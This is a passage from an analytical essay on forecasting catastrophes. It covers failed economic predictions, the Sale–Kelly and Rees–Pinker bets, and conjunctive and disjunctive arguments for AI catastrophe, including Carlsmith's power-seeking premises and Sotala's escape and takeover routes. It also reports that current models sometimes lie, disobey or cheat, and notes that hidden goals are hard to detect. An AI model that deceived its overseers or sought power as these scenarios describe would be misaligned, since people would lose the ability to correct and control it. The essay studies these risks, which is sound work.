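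The forecasts that people remember, such as Batra's and Yardeni's, predicted disasters that did not happen. They therefore give a misleading picture of economists, who on average failed to predict nearly all the disasters that occurred. Anyone who concluded from Batra's failure that warnings of a crash are always exaggerated would have been badly prepared for the 2008 financial crisis.

### Sale against Kelly

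In 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale published a history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution. At the end of the book he wrote that societies and ecosystems could not withstand modern industry for more than a few decades. Sale sympathised with the Luddites and used to smash computers with a sledgehammer in public. Kevin Kelly, executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed him and asked when the collapse would come.

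In *2020*, his own account in CounterPunch, Sale says he had never thought about a date and "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. He then named three measures of collapse, which Elon University has preserved in its collection of predictions about technology. The dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, in a depression many times worse than that of the 1930s. The poor would rise up within countries, and poor nations against rich ones. Environmental disasters would make places unlivable, such as Australia because of the ozone hole or Africa because of new diseases.

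Kelly, who had brought a cheque for $1,000, bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three. Sale had about $1,000 in his bank account. He reasoned that if he was right, nobody would be there to collect the money, and if he was wrong, it would not be worth much by then. They gave the cheques to William Patrick, who had edited books by both of them.

*Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints the decision Patrick announced on 31 December 2020. Patrick gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and a record hurricane season, and thought it hard to deny that the world was at least close to disaster. He gave the economic round to Kelly with "not much contest", since the leading currencies were sound and American share prices were near a record. He judged war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, weighing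 the growing middle class in China and India against terrorism, riots and armed supporters of Donald Trump. Kelly won because the bet required all three disasters to converge, though Patrick called the result "a squeaker".

Sale would have won on the same scoring if any one disaster had been enough. Before the bet, he had offered three ways to "measure" a collapse without saying whether one would do, so requiring just one or requiring all three would have been a fair reading of what he said. Kelly was the one who joined them with "and". If each disaster had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three was under 3% and the chance of at least one was 66%.

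The result also depends on how one reads the terms. Kelly's bet mentioned "significant" warfare and environmental disasters "of some significant size", but neither man defined "significant". Patrick asked whether the world was close to each disaster, but he could instead have asked whether Sale's own measures had come true.

| Disasters needed for Sale to win | Winner on Patrick's scoring | Winner on Sale's 1995 measures |
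|---|---|---|
| All three | Kelly | Kelly |
| Any two | Sale, barely | Kelly |
| Any one | Sale | Kelly |

Kelly wins under every rule on Sale's own measures. Australia was not unlivable, and the ozone layer was recovering under the Montreal Protocol. Kelly made this case to Patrick, though he allowed that Covid-19 made the environmental prediction half true. He also admitted that "close" was a poor word and said he would not have allowed it in a written contract. Patrick's scoring of the war round looks generous to Sale, since riots and a populist president fall far short of a rebellion by the poorest fifth of society.

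The date of the ruling also mattered. American unemployment was 14.8% in April 2020, the highest since the 1930s, but had fallen to 6.7% by December. A judge ruling in April would have found the economic round much harder to decide.

Sale refused to accept the verdict, saying the world was clearly much closer to his prediction, and Kelly called him a cad. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek People's Daily, 2021) quotes their remarks to *Wired*. Kelly had also offered a double-or-nothing bet on 2045, but Sale did not accept.

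Sale claimed more in his theory than in his three measures. In 2019 he wrote that the crises were so tightly connected that a failure at one point would cause failures at several others. If so, the disasters would arrive together, and it would hardly matter whether the bet required one or three. The pandemic was a severe test of this idea. A new disease reached every continent and shut down much of the world economy within weeks, yet no major currency collapsed and no poor country went to war with a rich one over it.

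### Rees against Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty" in *Our Final Century* (2003). His routes to collapse included nuclear war, engineered diseases, runaway technology and environmental damage. Spread evenly over 97 years, a 50% chance of collapse is about 0.7% a year, which gives an 85% chance of reaching 2026 without one. A 5% chance of collapse over the century would give a 99% chance of reaching 2026, so the years so far are only weak evidence for the lower forecast, by a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. Rees also left open what would count as the end of "our present civilisation", so it is unclear whether a nuclear war that killed a billion people would qualify.

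Martin Rees was more precise about biology. In 2002 he staked $1,000 on the website Long Bets that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. His book, as quoted in Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, instead says that such an event would have killed a million people by 2020. The website's terms, which the writer and musician Bob Ostertag reproduces, define bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. They say casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and they use the highest count from any of three health bodies. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

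Pinker and Rees each used one of the two forms of argument. Pinker argued conjunctively that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a deadly germ. Rees thought that with so many laboratories and hobbyists in the world, someone, somewhere, would do whatever could be done. Pinker's argument is strong against the risk of terrorism but much weaker against the risk of accidents, because an accident needs no malice and the people handling the germs already have the skill.

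Covid-19 killed 1.8 million people in 2020, most of them in the second half of the year, so it easily passed the threshold. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker says he would not have taken it otherwise. The outcome therefore depends on whether the virus spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Rees (2021), writing for both men in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, says they discussed the bet by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By June they feared that the bet might never be settled.

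The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) declared that month that Rees had already won. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men and co-author of a book on a possible laboratory leak, later expected Rees to pay up but thought this would be the wrong result.

Experts still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In a survey at the start of 2024, 168 scientists gave, on average, a 77% chance to a natural origin and a 21% chance to a research accident. The CIA said in January 2025 that it leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the data the group wanted.

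One can still score such a forecast roughly. If the chance of a laboratory accident is 21%, someone who gave Rees's event a 10% chance in advance has an expected halved Brier score of 0.18, against 0.25 for someone who said 50%. This comparison depends on accepting the 21% estimate.

The terms of both bets made them hard to settle. Sale and Kelly had a judge and a deadline but used vague words, so the loser rejected the verdict. Rees and Pinker agreed on a number, a period and whose statistics to use, but the winner depended on the source of the disease, which they could not establish. Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, who bet on metals, could settle their bet by looking up the prices. If Rees had bet on a million deaths from a new disease, whatever its source, he would have won by the end of 2020, but Pinker would not have taken that bet.

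### The four questions

The crisis Roubini described came in 2008, on a somewhat larger scale than he forecast. Batra's depression, Yardeni's recession, the perfect storm and the US recession expected for 2023 did not happen. Covid-19 reached Rees's threshold, though it is unclear whether it did so by a route he had listed.

When a forecast of disaster by several routes failed, the routes usually depended on a shared assumption. Yardeni assumed that firms would not repair their software in time, and in 2012 Roubini assumed that central banks could do little more. Sale thought one disaster would bring on the others. The links that Roubini described in February 2008 were real, and he could name the loans and institutions that created them, whereas Sale described links in much more general terms.

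More of these forecasters gave probabilities than did forecasters of famine or nuclear war. The table gives the halved Brier scores of four forecasts that did not come true.

| Forecast | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini in 2011, perfect storm from 2013 | 33% | 0.11 |
| Economists surveyed in October 2022, US recession within a year | 63% | 0.40 |
| Yardeni, recession from the year-2000 fault | 70% | 0.49 |
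| Bloomberg's model in October 2022, US recession within a year | 100% | 1.00 |

Roubini, who is known for his lists of risks, gave the lowest probability of these forecasts, while Batra was certain based on one main cause. This is some evidence that listing many risks does not lead to overconfidence. But all of these forecasts were false alarms, so the lowest probability was bound to look best. Roubini's figure was also for several problems combining, and he never gave a probability for his later claim that any one of them would be enough.

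The most obvious omission from the economic lists was a pandemic. Covid-19 caused the American recession of 2020, which lasted only two months but was the sharpest since the 1940s. Rees had worried about disease for years, but his bet excluded natural outbreaks. The forecasters also tended to overlook how people would respond once trouble started, such as by finding another supplier, lending to a bank or developing a vaccine within a year.

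## Arguments for AI catastrophe by many routes, 2016 to today

The deadlines for most of the forecasts described so far have passed, but most arguments that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe have deadlines decades away, so nobody can score them yet. The people who make these arguments have written more openly about the form of their reasoning than Ehrlich or Russell did. Some list routes to disaster and others list steps that must all occur, and they have argued over whether this choice distorts the answer.

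### A fault tree without numbers

In 2016 two of the researchers who later modelled fourteen routes to nuclear war applied the reactor engineers' fault tree to AI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than people in every respect. They assumed it would come from a "seed AI", a system that improves itself and then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. Near the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold:

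1. self-improvement can produce a superintelligence;
2. somebody builds a seed AI;
3. attempts to contain it fail;
4. attempts to give it safe goals fail;
5. it does not adopt safe goals of its own accord;
6. nobody can deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

Lower down, the tree branches into alternatives. The seed AI might be a program of new design, a digital copy of a human brain, or something else. An approach to making its goals safe can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each can happen before or during the self-improvement, which makes ten ways to fail. If the ten were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the approach would fail 40% of the time. At 10% each, it would fail 65% of the time.

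Barrett and Baum gave no such figures because they thought most of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves break, but there are no comparable records for superintelligence.

The result also depends heavily on whether a branching point means "and" or "or". Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the resulting superintelligence escapes its restrictions. Their next sentence restates this with "and". If each safeguard has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 51% with "or" and 9% with "and". At two other branching points they write "AND/OR?" because they did not know which was right, which is better than picking one.

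### Any one could be enough

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued that there are several pathways to catastrophe and that each could be sufficient by itself, so blocking one is not enough. He was replying to critics who had complained that the usual story needs a long series of events, in which the AI escapes, becomes powerful and takes over the world before anyone stops it.

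In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) sorted possible routes to AI catastrophe into a table. An AI might become dangerous by growing more intelligent in general, or only by becoming very good at one thing, such as designing germs or manipulating people. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit. It might also stay officially confined while its owners followed all its advice. In one of his scenarios, firms and governments hand over one task after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In another, several fairly weak AIs each attack early because they expect a stronger rival to act first.

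The options in Sotala's table combine in more than 300 ways, but this does not make disaster more likely, because dividing a danger more finely does not change its size. The philosopher Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that one could divide the harm from disinformation into the harm done on Monday and the harm done on Tuesday. The table is still an answer to critics who think that refuting one detailed story rules out the danger.

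The table also mixes two endpoints. One is an AI powerful enough to dominate the world completely, and the other is an AI with what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, enough to cause a disaster that kills at least ten million people. The second is much easier to reach, so a single total for both would be little help in estimating the chance of human extinction.

A commenter on the earlier posts objected that Sotala had left out everything people might do in response. The commenter compared the scenarios to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws a punch and then freezes while the teacher shows the correct reply. An AI's first attempt to escape might also fail because of an ordinary software crash. Sotala answered that the first step was to work out what would happen if nobody intervened, and the next was to look for the best places to intervene. This is sensible for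 planning, but a forecast has to include the interventions.

### Six conditions by 2070

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known conjunctive argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

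| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
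| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable". Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would raise it to 12%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 2%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. It covered only one kind of AI catastrophe, and he wrote that there were many other reasons to worry.

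Two months after that revision, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%. Posting as So8res (2022), he argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that many things must go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He grouped them under three headings. The state of the world must allow somebody to use AGI to make things safe. Researchers must solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. The first organisation to build AGI must behave well, which includes telling real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and not leaking the technology. Like Carlsmith, he left out deliberate misuse by people.

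### The same statement in two forms

Saying that ruin follows if any of these things goes wrong is the same as saying that survival requires all of them to go right, and Soares says both. Carlsmith's argument can also be stated either way. If catastrophe requires all six of his premises to be true, humanity avoids it when any one is false, so his conjunctive argument for catastrophe is also a many-pathway argument for survival.

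*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Powerful AI may prove too hard to build, governments may ban the research, powerful systems may have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper estimates the chance that each one succeeds, assuming the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the chances of failure to get the chance of destruction.

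| Chance of each way to survive | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% each | 0.01% |
| 50% each | 6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 48% |
| 10% each | 66% |

The form is identical in every row, and the answers range from negligible to worse than even. (Cappelen and colleagues write that their strongest optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as their pessimist does. It is the chance of destruction that differs by that factor. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.)

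Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who gives powerful AI at least a 20% chance of arriving must either give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would work, or accept a risk of destruction above 5%. The arithmetic is right, but they are considering the next few thousand years, and they count humanity as destroyed even if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. Their 5% is therefore a much weaker claim than Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

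Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how far one success can make up for several failures, not about the form of the argument, since anyone can restate one form as the other. In Carlsmith's account, people avoid this catastrophe if they stop the power-seeking before it spreads, whatever went wrong earlier. Soares thinks solving alignment achieves little if the organisation with the solution has no time to use it, though he allows that a very good technical solution might make up for poor management.

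Whether survival needs every safeguard or only one also determines how the risk changes when safeguards work or fail together. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of working and survival needs all of them, the chance of ruin is 94% when they are independent and 50% when they always work or fail together. If one working safeguard is enough, the chance of ruin rises from 6% to 50% when they are linked in this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several safety techniques because no known technique is reliable enough alone. How much the extra ones help depends on whether they all share a weakness, as the generators at Fukushima did when the tsunami hit.

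### Long chains and long lists

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance. Yudkowsky returned to this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* when Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

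Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, saw three common faults in such chains. First, people forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened, and even those who remember find it hard to imagine how much those stages would have changed their minds. Second, people treat stages as essential when the event could happen without them. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any event look very unlikely.

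Several readers disliked the word "fallacy". Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is correct if each one assumes the stages before it, though the method is easy to misuse. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the team behind Tetlock's tournament results, had used such breakdowns all the time. Carlsmith avoided the first fault by making each of his premises conditional on the others, but it is still hard to judge how much the earlier steps would change one's estimate. Someone estimating his fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. That would suggest that people were bad at controlling AI, but it would also frighten governments into action.

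As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, long lists of routes have the opposite fault to long lists of steps. The two forms are equivalent, so either can mislead in either direction. Suppose six independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, but a cautious person estimates 70% for each. The chance that all six hold then comes out at 12% instead of 53%. This error greatly understates the danger if the six are steps to catastrophe, and greatly overstates it if they are requirements for survival.

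Soares expected this objection. He agreed that his conditions are linked, and wrote that adding more problems could not push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose survival needs three things to go right, each with a 95% chance if humanity becomes much more competent about AI and a 30% chance if it does not.

| Chance that humanity becomes competent | Survival, three requirements | Survival, six requirements |
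|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 6% |
| 40% | 36% | 29% |

Doubling the list matters much less than changing the premise. Soares's figure of more than 90% is therefore close to a direct judgement that humanity has less than a 10% chance of becoming competent in time. His main evidence is the American government's response to Covid-19, including its restrictions on private testing. This is fair evidence of how officials behave under pressure, but a single pandemic cannot justify so extreme a figure. Researchers also developed effective vaccines within a year during the same pandemic.

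A commenter called titotal pointed out a missing premise. Soares assumes that an early AGI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity. If it had a 50% chance of winning and could try only once, the 90% would fall to 45%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is far below what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice against itself. Unlike a takeover of the world, Go has fixed rules and lets players see the whole board. But many systems might make many attempts, and even a modest chance of success each time would then add up.

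### Two lists from 2026

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* in July 2026. He groups the bad outcomes into overlapping categories. People might use AI for a catastrophic attack, or lose control of it. A few people might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might gain the upper hand over democracies. The last is a "hot mess" with no single cause, as when the great powers stumbled into the First World War. He thinks this is the most likely way for AI to turn out badly.

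Barak gives more weight to a "hot mess" than to any named route. This is partly a residual category, the entry that people in the car experiment neglected. It would be hard to show that a hot mess had not happened, because a decade of unemployment, terrorism and tension with China might count as one or might just be a bad decade.

Barak also points out that preventing one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies keeps them from terrorists, but it concentrates power. If a restriction cut the risk of an attack from 4% to 2% and raised the risk of a seizure of power from 2% to 4%, the total would not change. Anyone who adds up the benefits of safety measures one route at a time will miss this. Barak himself gives no probabilities, and he expects things to go well on the whole.

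In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offered a way to avoid counting the same disaster twice. They describe four mechanisms: systems with the wrong aims, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that leads developers to cut corners. These overlap too much to add up, since competition may weaken the safeguards that would have stopped a terrorist. So they divide the outcomes instead of the causes:

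P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(it proves permanent, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

An existential outcome here means extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It can follow a catastrophe, or it can happen without one if people gradually hand over control and can never take it back. Because one route requires a catastrophe and the other requires that none occurs, the two cannot overlap, however entangled their causes are, and their probabilities can be added. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, one in ten catastrophes led to an existential outcome, and the gradual route had a 3% chance, the total chance of an existential outcome would be 2% plus 3%, or 5%.

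This also prevents a forecaster from presenting the chance of a severe crisis as the chance of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers, so their equation only organises a forecast. Someone who overestimates the chance of catastrophe will still get a total that is too high.

### What the routes share

Almost every AI takeover scenario depends on three premises. The systems must be capable enough to take over, they must have aims that differ from ours, and people must fail to correct them in time. If these have probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the ones before, the combined probability of all the routes that depend on them is at most 15%, however many ways an AI might escape from a laboratory.

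Other routes need only some of the premises, or none.

| Premise that fails | Routes that could remain |
|---|---|
| AI is capable enough to take over | Terrorists using it to design a disease; accidents in power grids or hospitals; disinformation and mass unemployment |
| Its aims differ from ours | Misuse; a few people seizing power with obedient systems; an arms race that ends in war |
| People fail to correct it in time | Misuse and seizures of power by those who control the corrected systems |

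A reader of Sotala's early posts gave the example of a computer that helps a terrorist design viruses, a clear case of misuse. The computer could do this without having goals, being able to improve itself, or escaping confinement.

Bales examined whether AI could still cause a catastrophe if the takeover premises were false. He assumed that no AI would have limitless ambitions, that no single power would dominate the world, and that change would be slow enough for people to follow. Even so, he thought cyberattacks, surveillance, new weapons, accidents and job losses might worsen one another until they caused a catastrophe. This resembles Platt's "crisis of crises" of 1969. Bales claimed only that the possibility was plausible enough to study, and he deliberately left out the benefits of AI, such as better defences against cyberattacks, so his paper is not a forecast.

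The arguments about AI are therefore less vulnerable to a single mistake than Ehrlich's, which mostly failed once the food supply held up. But the routes that remain possible when one premise is wrong are generally less likely to end in extinction. A terrorist with an engineered disease could kill a great many people, but governments would still respond with quarantines and vaccines. Anyone who cites misuse to support a high probability of extinction needs to show that misuse could cause it.

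*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* offers some evidence about the second premise. Barak reports that current models sometimes lie, disobey or cheat in ways related to their task, but mostly do not pretend to help while pursuing an unrelated goal. If that continues, people can use one AI to watch another without fearing that the two will conspire. He admits that hidden goals are difficult to test for and will get harder to test for as models become more aware of their situation, so the absence of detected plots is only moderately reassuring.

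### The four questions

By December 2026, no route had led to a catastrophe on the scale forecast, but this is so far very little evidence about which forecast is better. If Soares's 90% is spread evenly over fifty years, the yearly risk is about 4.5%, and the chance of no catastrophe from 2022 to 2026 is 83%. Carlsmith's 5%, spread the same way, gives a chance of more than 99%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours Carlsmith's estimate by only 1.2 to 1, and by less if both men expected most of the danger to come later, when AI would be more capable.

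Progress in AI is better evidence, at least about Carlsmith's first two premises. Barak mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a 125-page summary of its reasoning. Companies plainly have strong incentives to build such systems. If the first two premises are now certain, Carlsmith's original total doubles to about 10%, even if his figures for the other four, including those about alignment, stay the same. He might well change those four too. Systems that arrive early leave less time for safety work, but they also let researchers study real models instead of imagined ones.

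Only Carlsmith gave a probability for every step and showed how he combined them. Soares gave a total without a calculation, and Cappelen and colleagues calculated totals for several imaginary people. The rest gave no figures. A forecast of 5% gets a halved Brier score of 0.0025 if there is no catastrophe by 2070, and 0.90 if there is. A forecast of 90% gets 0.81 or 0.01 in the same two cases. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live until then.

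The premises shared by the AI arguments have not failed, whereas the food premise did in the 1970s. The capability premise has grown stronger, and the other two are still disputed.

The oldest list, Barrett and Baum's from 2016, already looks dated, though it is too early to say what the lists have missed. It gave separate branches to copies of human brains and to an internet that "wakes up". The systems that worry people today learned mostly from enormous amounts of text, and they fit under headings such as "other novel design". The forecasters of famine had included no such headings. Barrett and Baum also described training an AI by reward and punishment, which is close to what companies now do.

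### Another false alarm?

In *The Doom Franchise*, published in November 2026, Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, groups warnings about AI with *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*. He writes that in each case somebody extended an exponential curve until it reached disaster and used numbers or a computer to make the result look scientific. The political scientist John Mueller had also placed AI in a line of failed alarms that September.

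These arguments do resemble the earlier forecasts in some ways. Soares's list shares a weakness with World3's seven runs, because in both, many results that look separate depend on one premise. Sotala's critic complained, as the economists did in 1973, that the story left out how people would respond. Someone who knows how those earlier forecasts turned out has good reason to distrust a figure of 90% that comes with a long list.

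The record of past alarms is a much weaker reason to believe that the danger is small. The alarms are a selected group, and the fact that a disaster did not happen is usually only modest evidence against the person who feared it. Not all of the alarms were false, either. Recht includes climate activists, with whom he has more sympathy, and the warming they warned of has arrived, though not the worst of what some of them feared.

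In the resource cases, rising prices also helped prevent disaster by pushing people to save or replace whatever was scarce. AI may lack an equivalent safeguard, since nothing as automatic pushes people to make it safer as it becomes more dangerous. Customers want reliable systems and companies fear lawsuits, which gives companies some incentive to be careful, but those incentives work best against failures that people can see and survive. Rising prices also work when nobody foresees the problem, whereas someone would have to be looking for hidden aims to catch an AI that has them.

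Carlsmith adds that earlier technological accidents were passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but has no goals, whereas an AI seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. The Cold War is a partial exception. Both sides faced intelligent opponents for forty years and avoided nuclear war, largely because each feared retaliation, but it is unclear what would deter an AI that had already gained the advantage.

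Another difference is that population growth began to slow just as Ehrlich and von Foerster expected it to continue or accelerate, while AI has lately advanced faster than most forecasters expected. That removes one common reason for dismissing the warnings about AI, but it supports only the premise about capability. Fast progress does not show that the systems will have the wrong aims.

Recht calls scenarios like *AI 2027*, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next until people lose control, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what the AI companies say they want to build and have vast sums to spend on. He is criticizing the forecasters for taking credit for predicting other people's plans. But his remark also weakens his comparison with the 1970s, because nobody was spending trillions of dollars to bring about the famines predicted then. If the scenarios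 are plans, the capable systems in them are more likely to appear, and the main dispute is then whether their makers can control them.

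## How to elicit probabilities for a catastrophe with many routes, 2022 to today

Carlsmith reached his 5% and Soares his 90% each by answering questions he had set himself. Researchers can also elicit probabilities by asking many people the same questions, which lets others compare the answers and eventually score some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, has run several large projects of this kind since 2022.

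### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on the various dangers, and superforecasters, who had earned their good records on questions about the near future. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that it had 169 forecasters and four stages. Participants forecast alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

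The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years, but they could not pay anyone for correctly forecasting extinction. For the long-range questions, they rewarded persuasive explanations and good predictions of other people's forecasts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
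| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left, and catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. In the rows about AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

The superforecasters' median probabilities for extinction by AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases add up to less than 0.5%, under half of their 1% for extinction by any cause. Medians need not add up exactly, but this is the opposite of what happened when Tetlock's experts judged scenarios for Canada and their separate figures added up to more than the whole. Judging routes separately therefore does not inflate everyone's figures.

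Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. People who were only weighing evidence should have treated the other side's opinion as evidence and moved towards it. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a bad score. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

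The choice of experts probably mattered as well. About half of them dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, with eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included a severe fall in population or well-being as well as extinction, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and about which outcomes to count.

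### The same question in two formats

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

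The follow-up asked for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage and also added the examples, so either change could have caused the drop. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of rain and elections, and "1 in X" odds in lotteries. The examples went down to 1 in 10 million, which may have made very small numbers seem normal.

The smaller answers should not be treated as the more careful ones. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If that is any guide to our own, natural causes alone give a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 13,000 by 2100, more than a thousand times the public's second answer. Members of the public may have no stable opinion on the question. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two earlier surveys with identical wording and more than 200 people each, whose medians were 1% and 0.00001%.

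The institute did not give the tournament's forecasters the "1 in X" version. They had thought about the subject for longer and were more used to small probabilities, so it would probably have affected them less. But even a hundredfold reduction would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%.

Wording affects specialists too. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, randomly assigns people different versions of a question, as its *FAQ* explains. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second version covers only some of the ways that outcome could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. As in the experiments on unpacking, naming one route to disaster seems to have raised the estimate.

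### Panels and models in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then caused directly by AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

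In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI models similar questions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives both sets of answers. The models' figures are the median of four leading systems.

| Chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
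| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Experts asked in 2022 put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and those asked in 2026 put it at 5%. The 2026 panel consisted of different people, a smaller share of whom study existential risk professionally, so the drop probably reflects the change in panel more than any reassuring developments in AI.

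AI models now forecast almost as well as the best people, but that record comes from questions answered within months. Ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasting programs by a margin that could easily be chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The models also search the web before they answer (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), so they can read what human forecasters have published and are not an independent check on them. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

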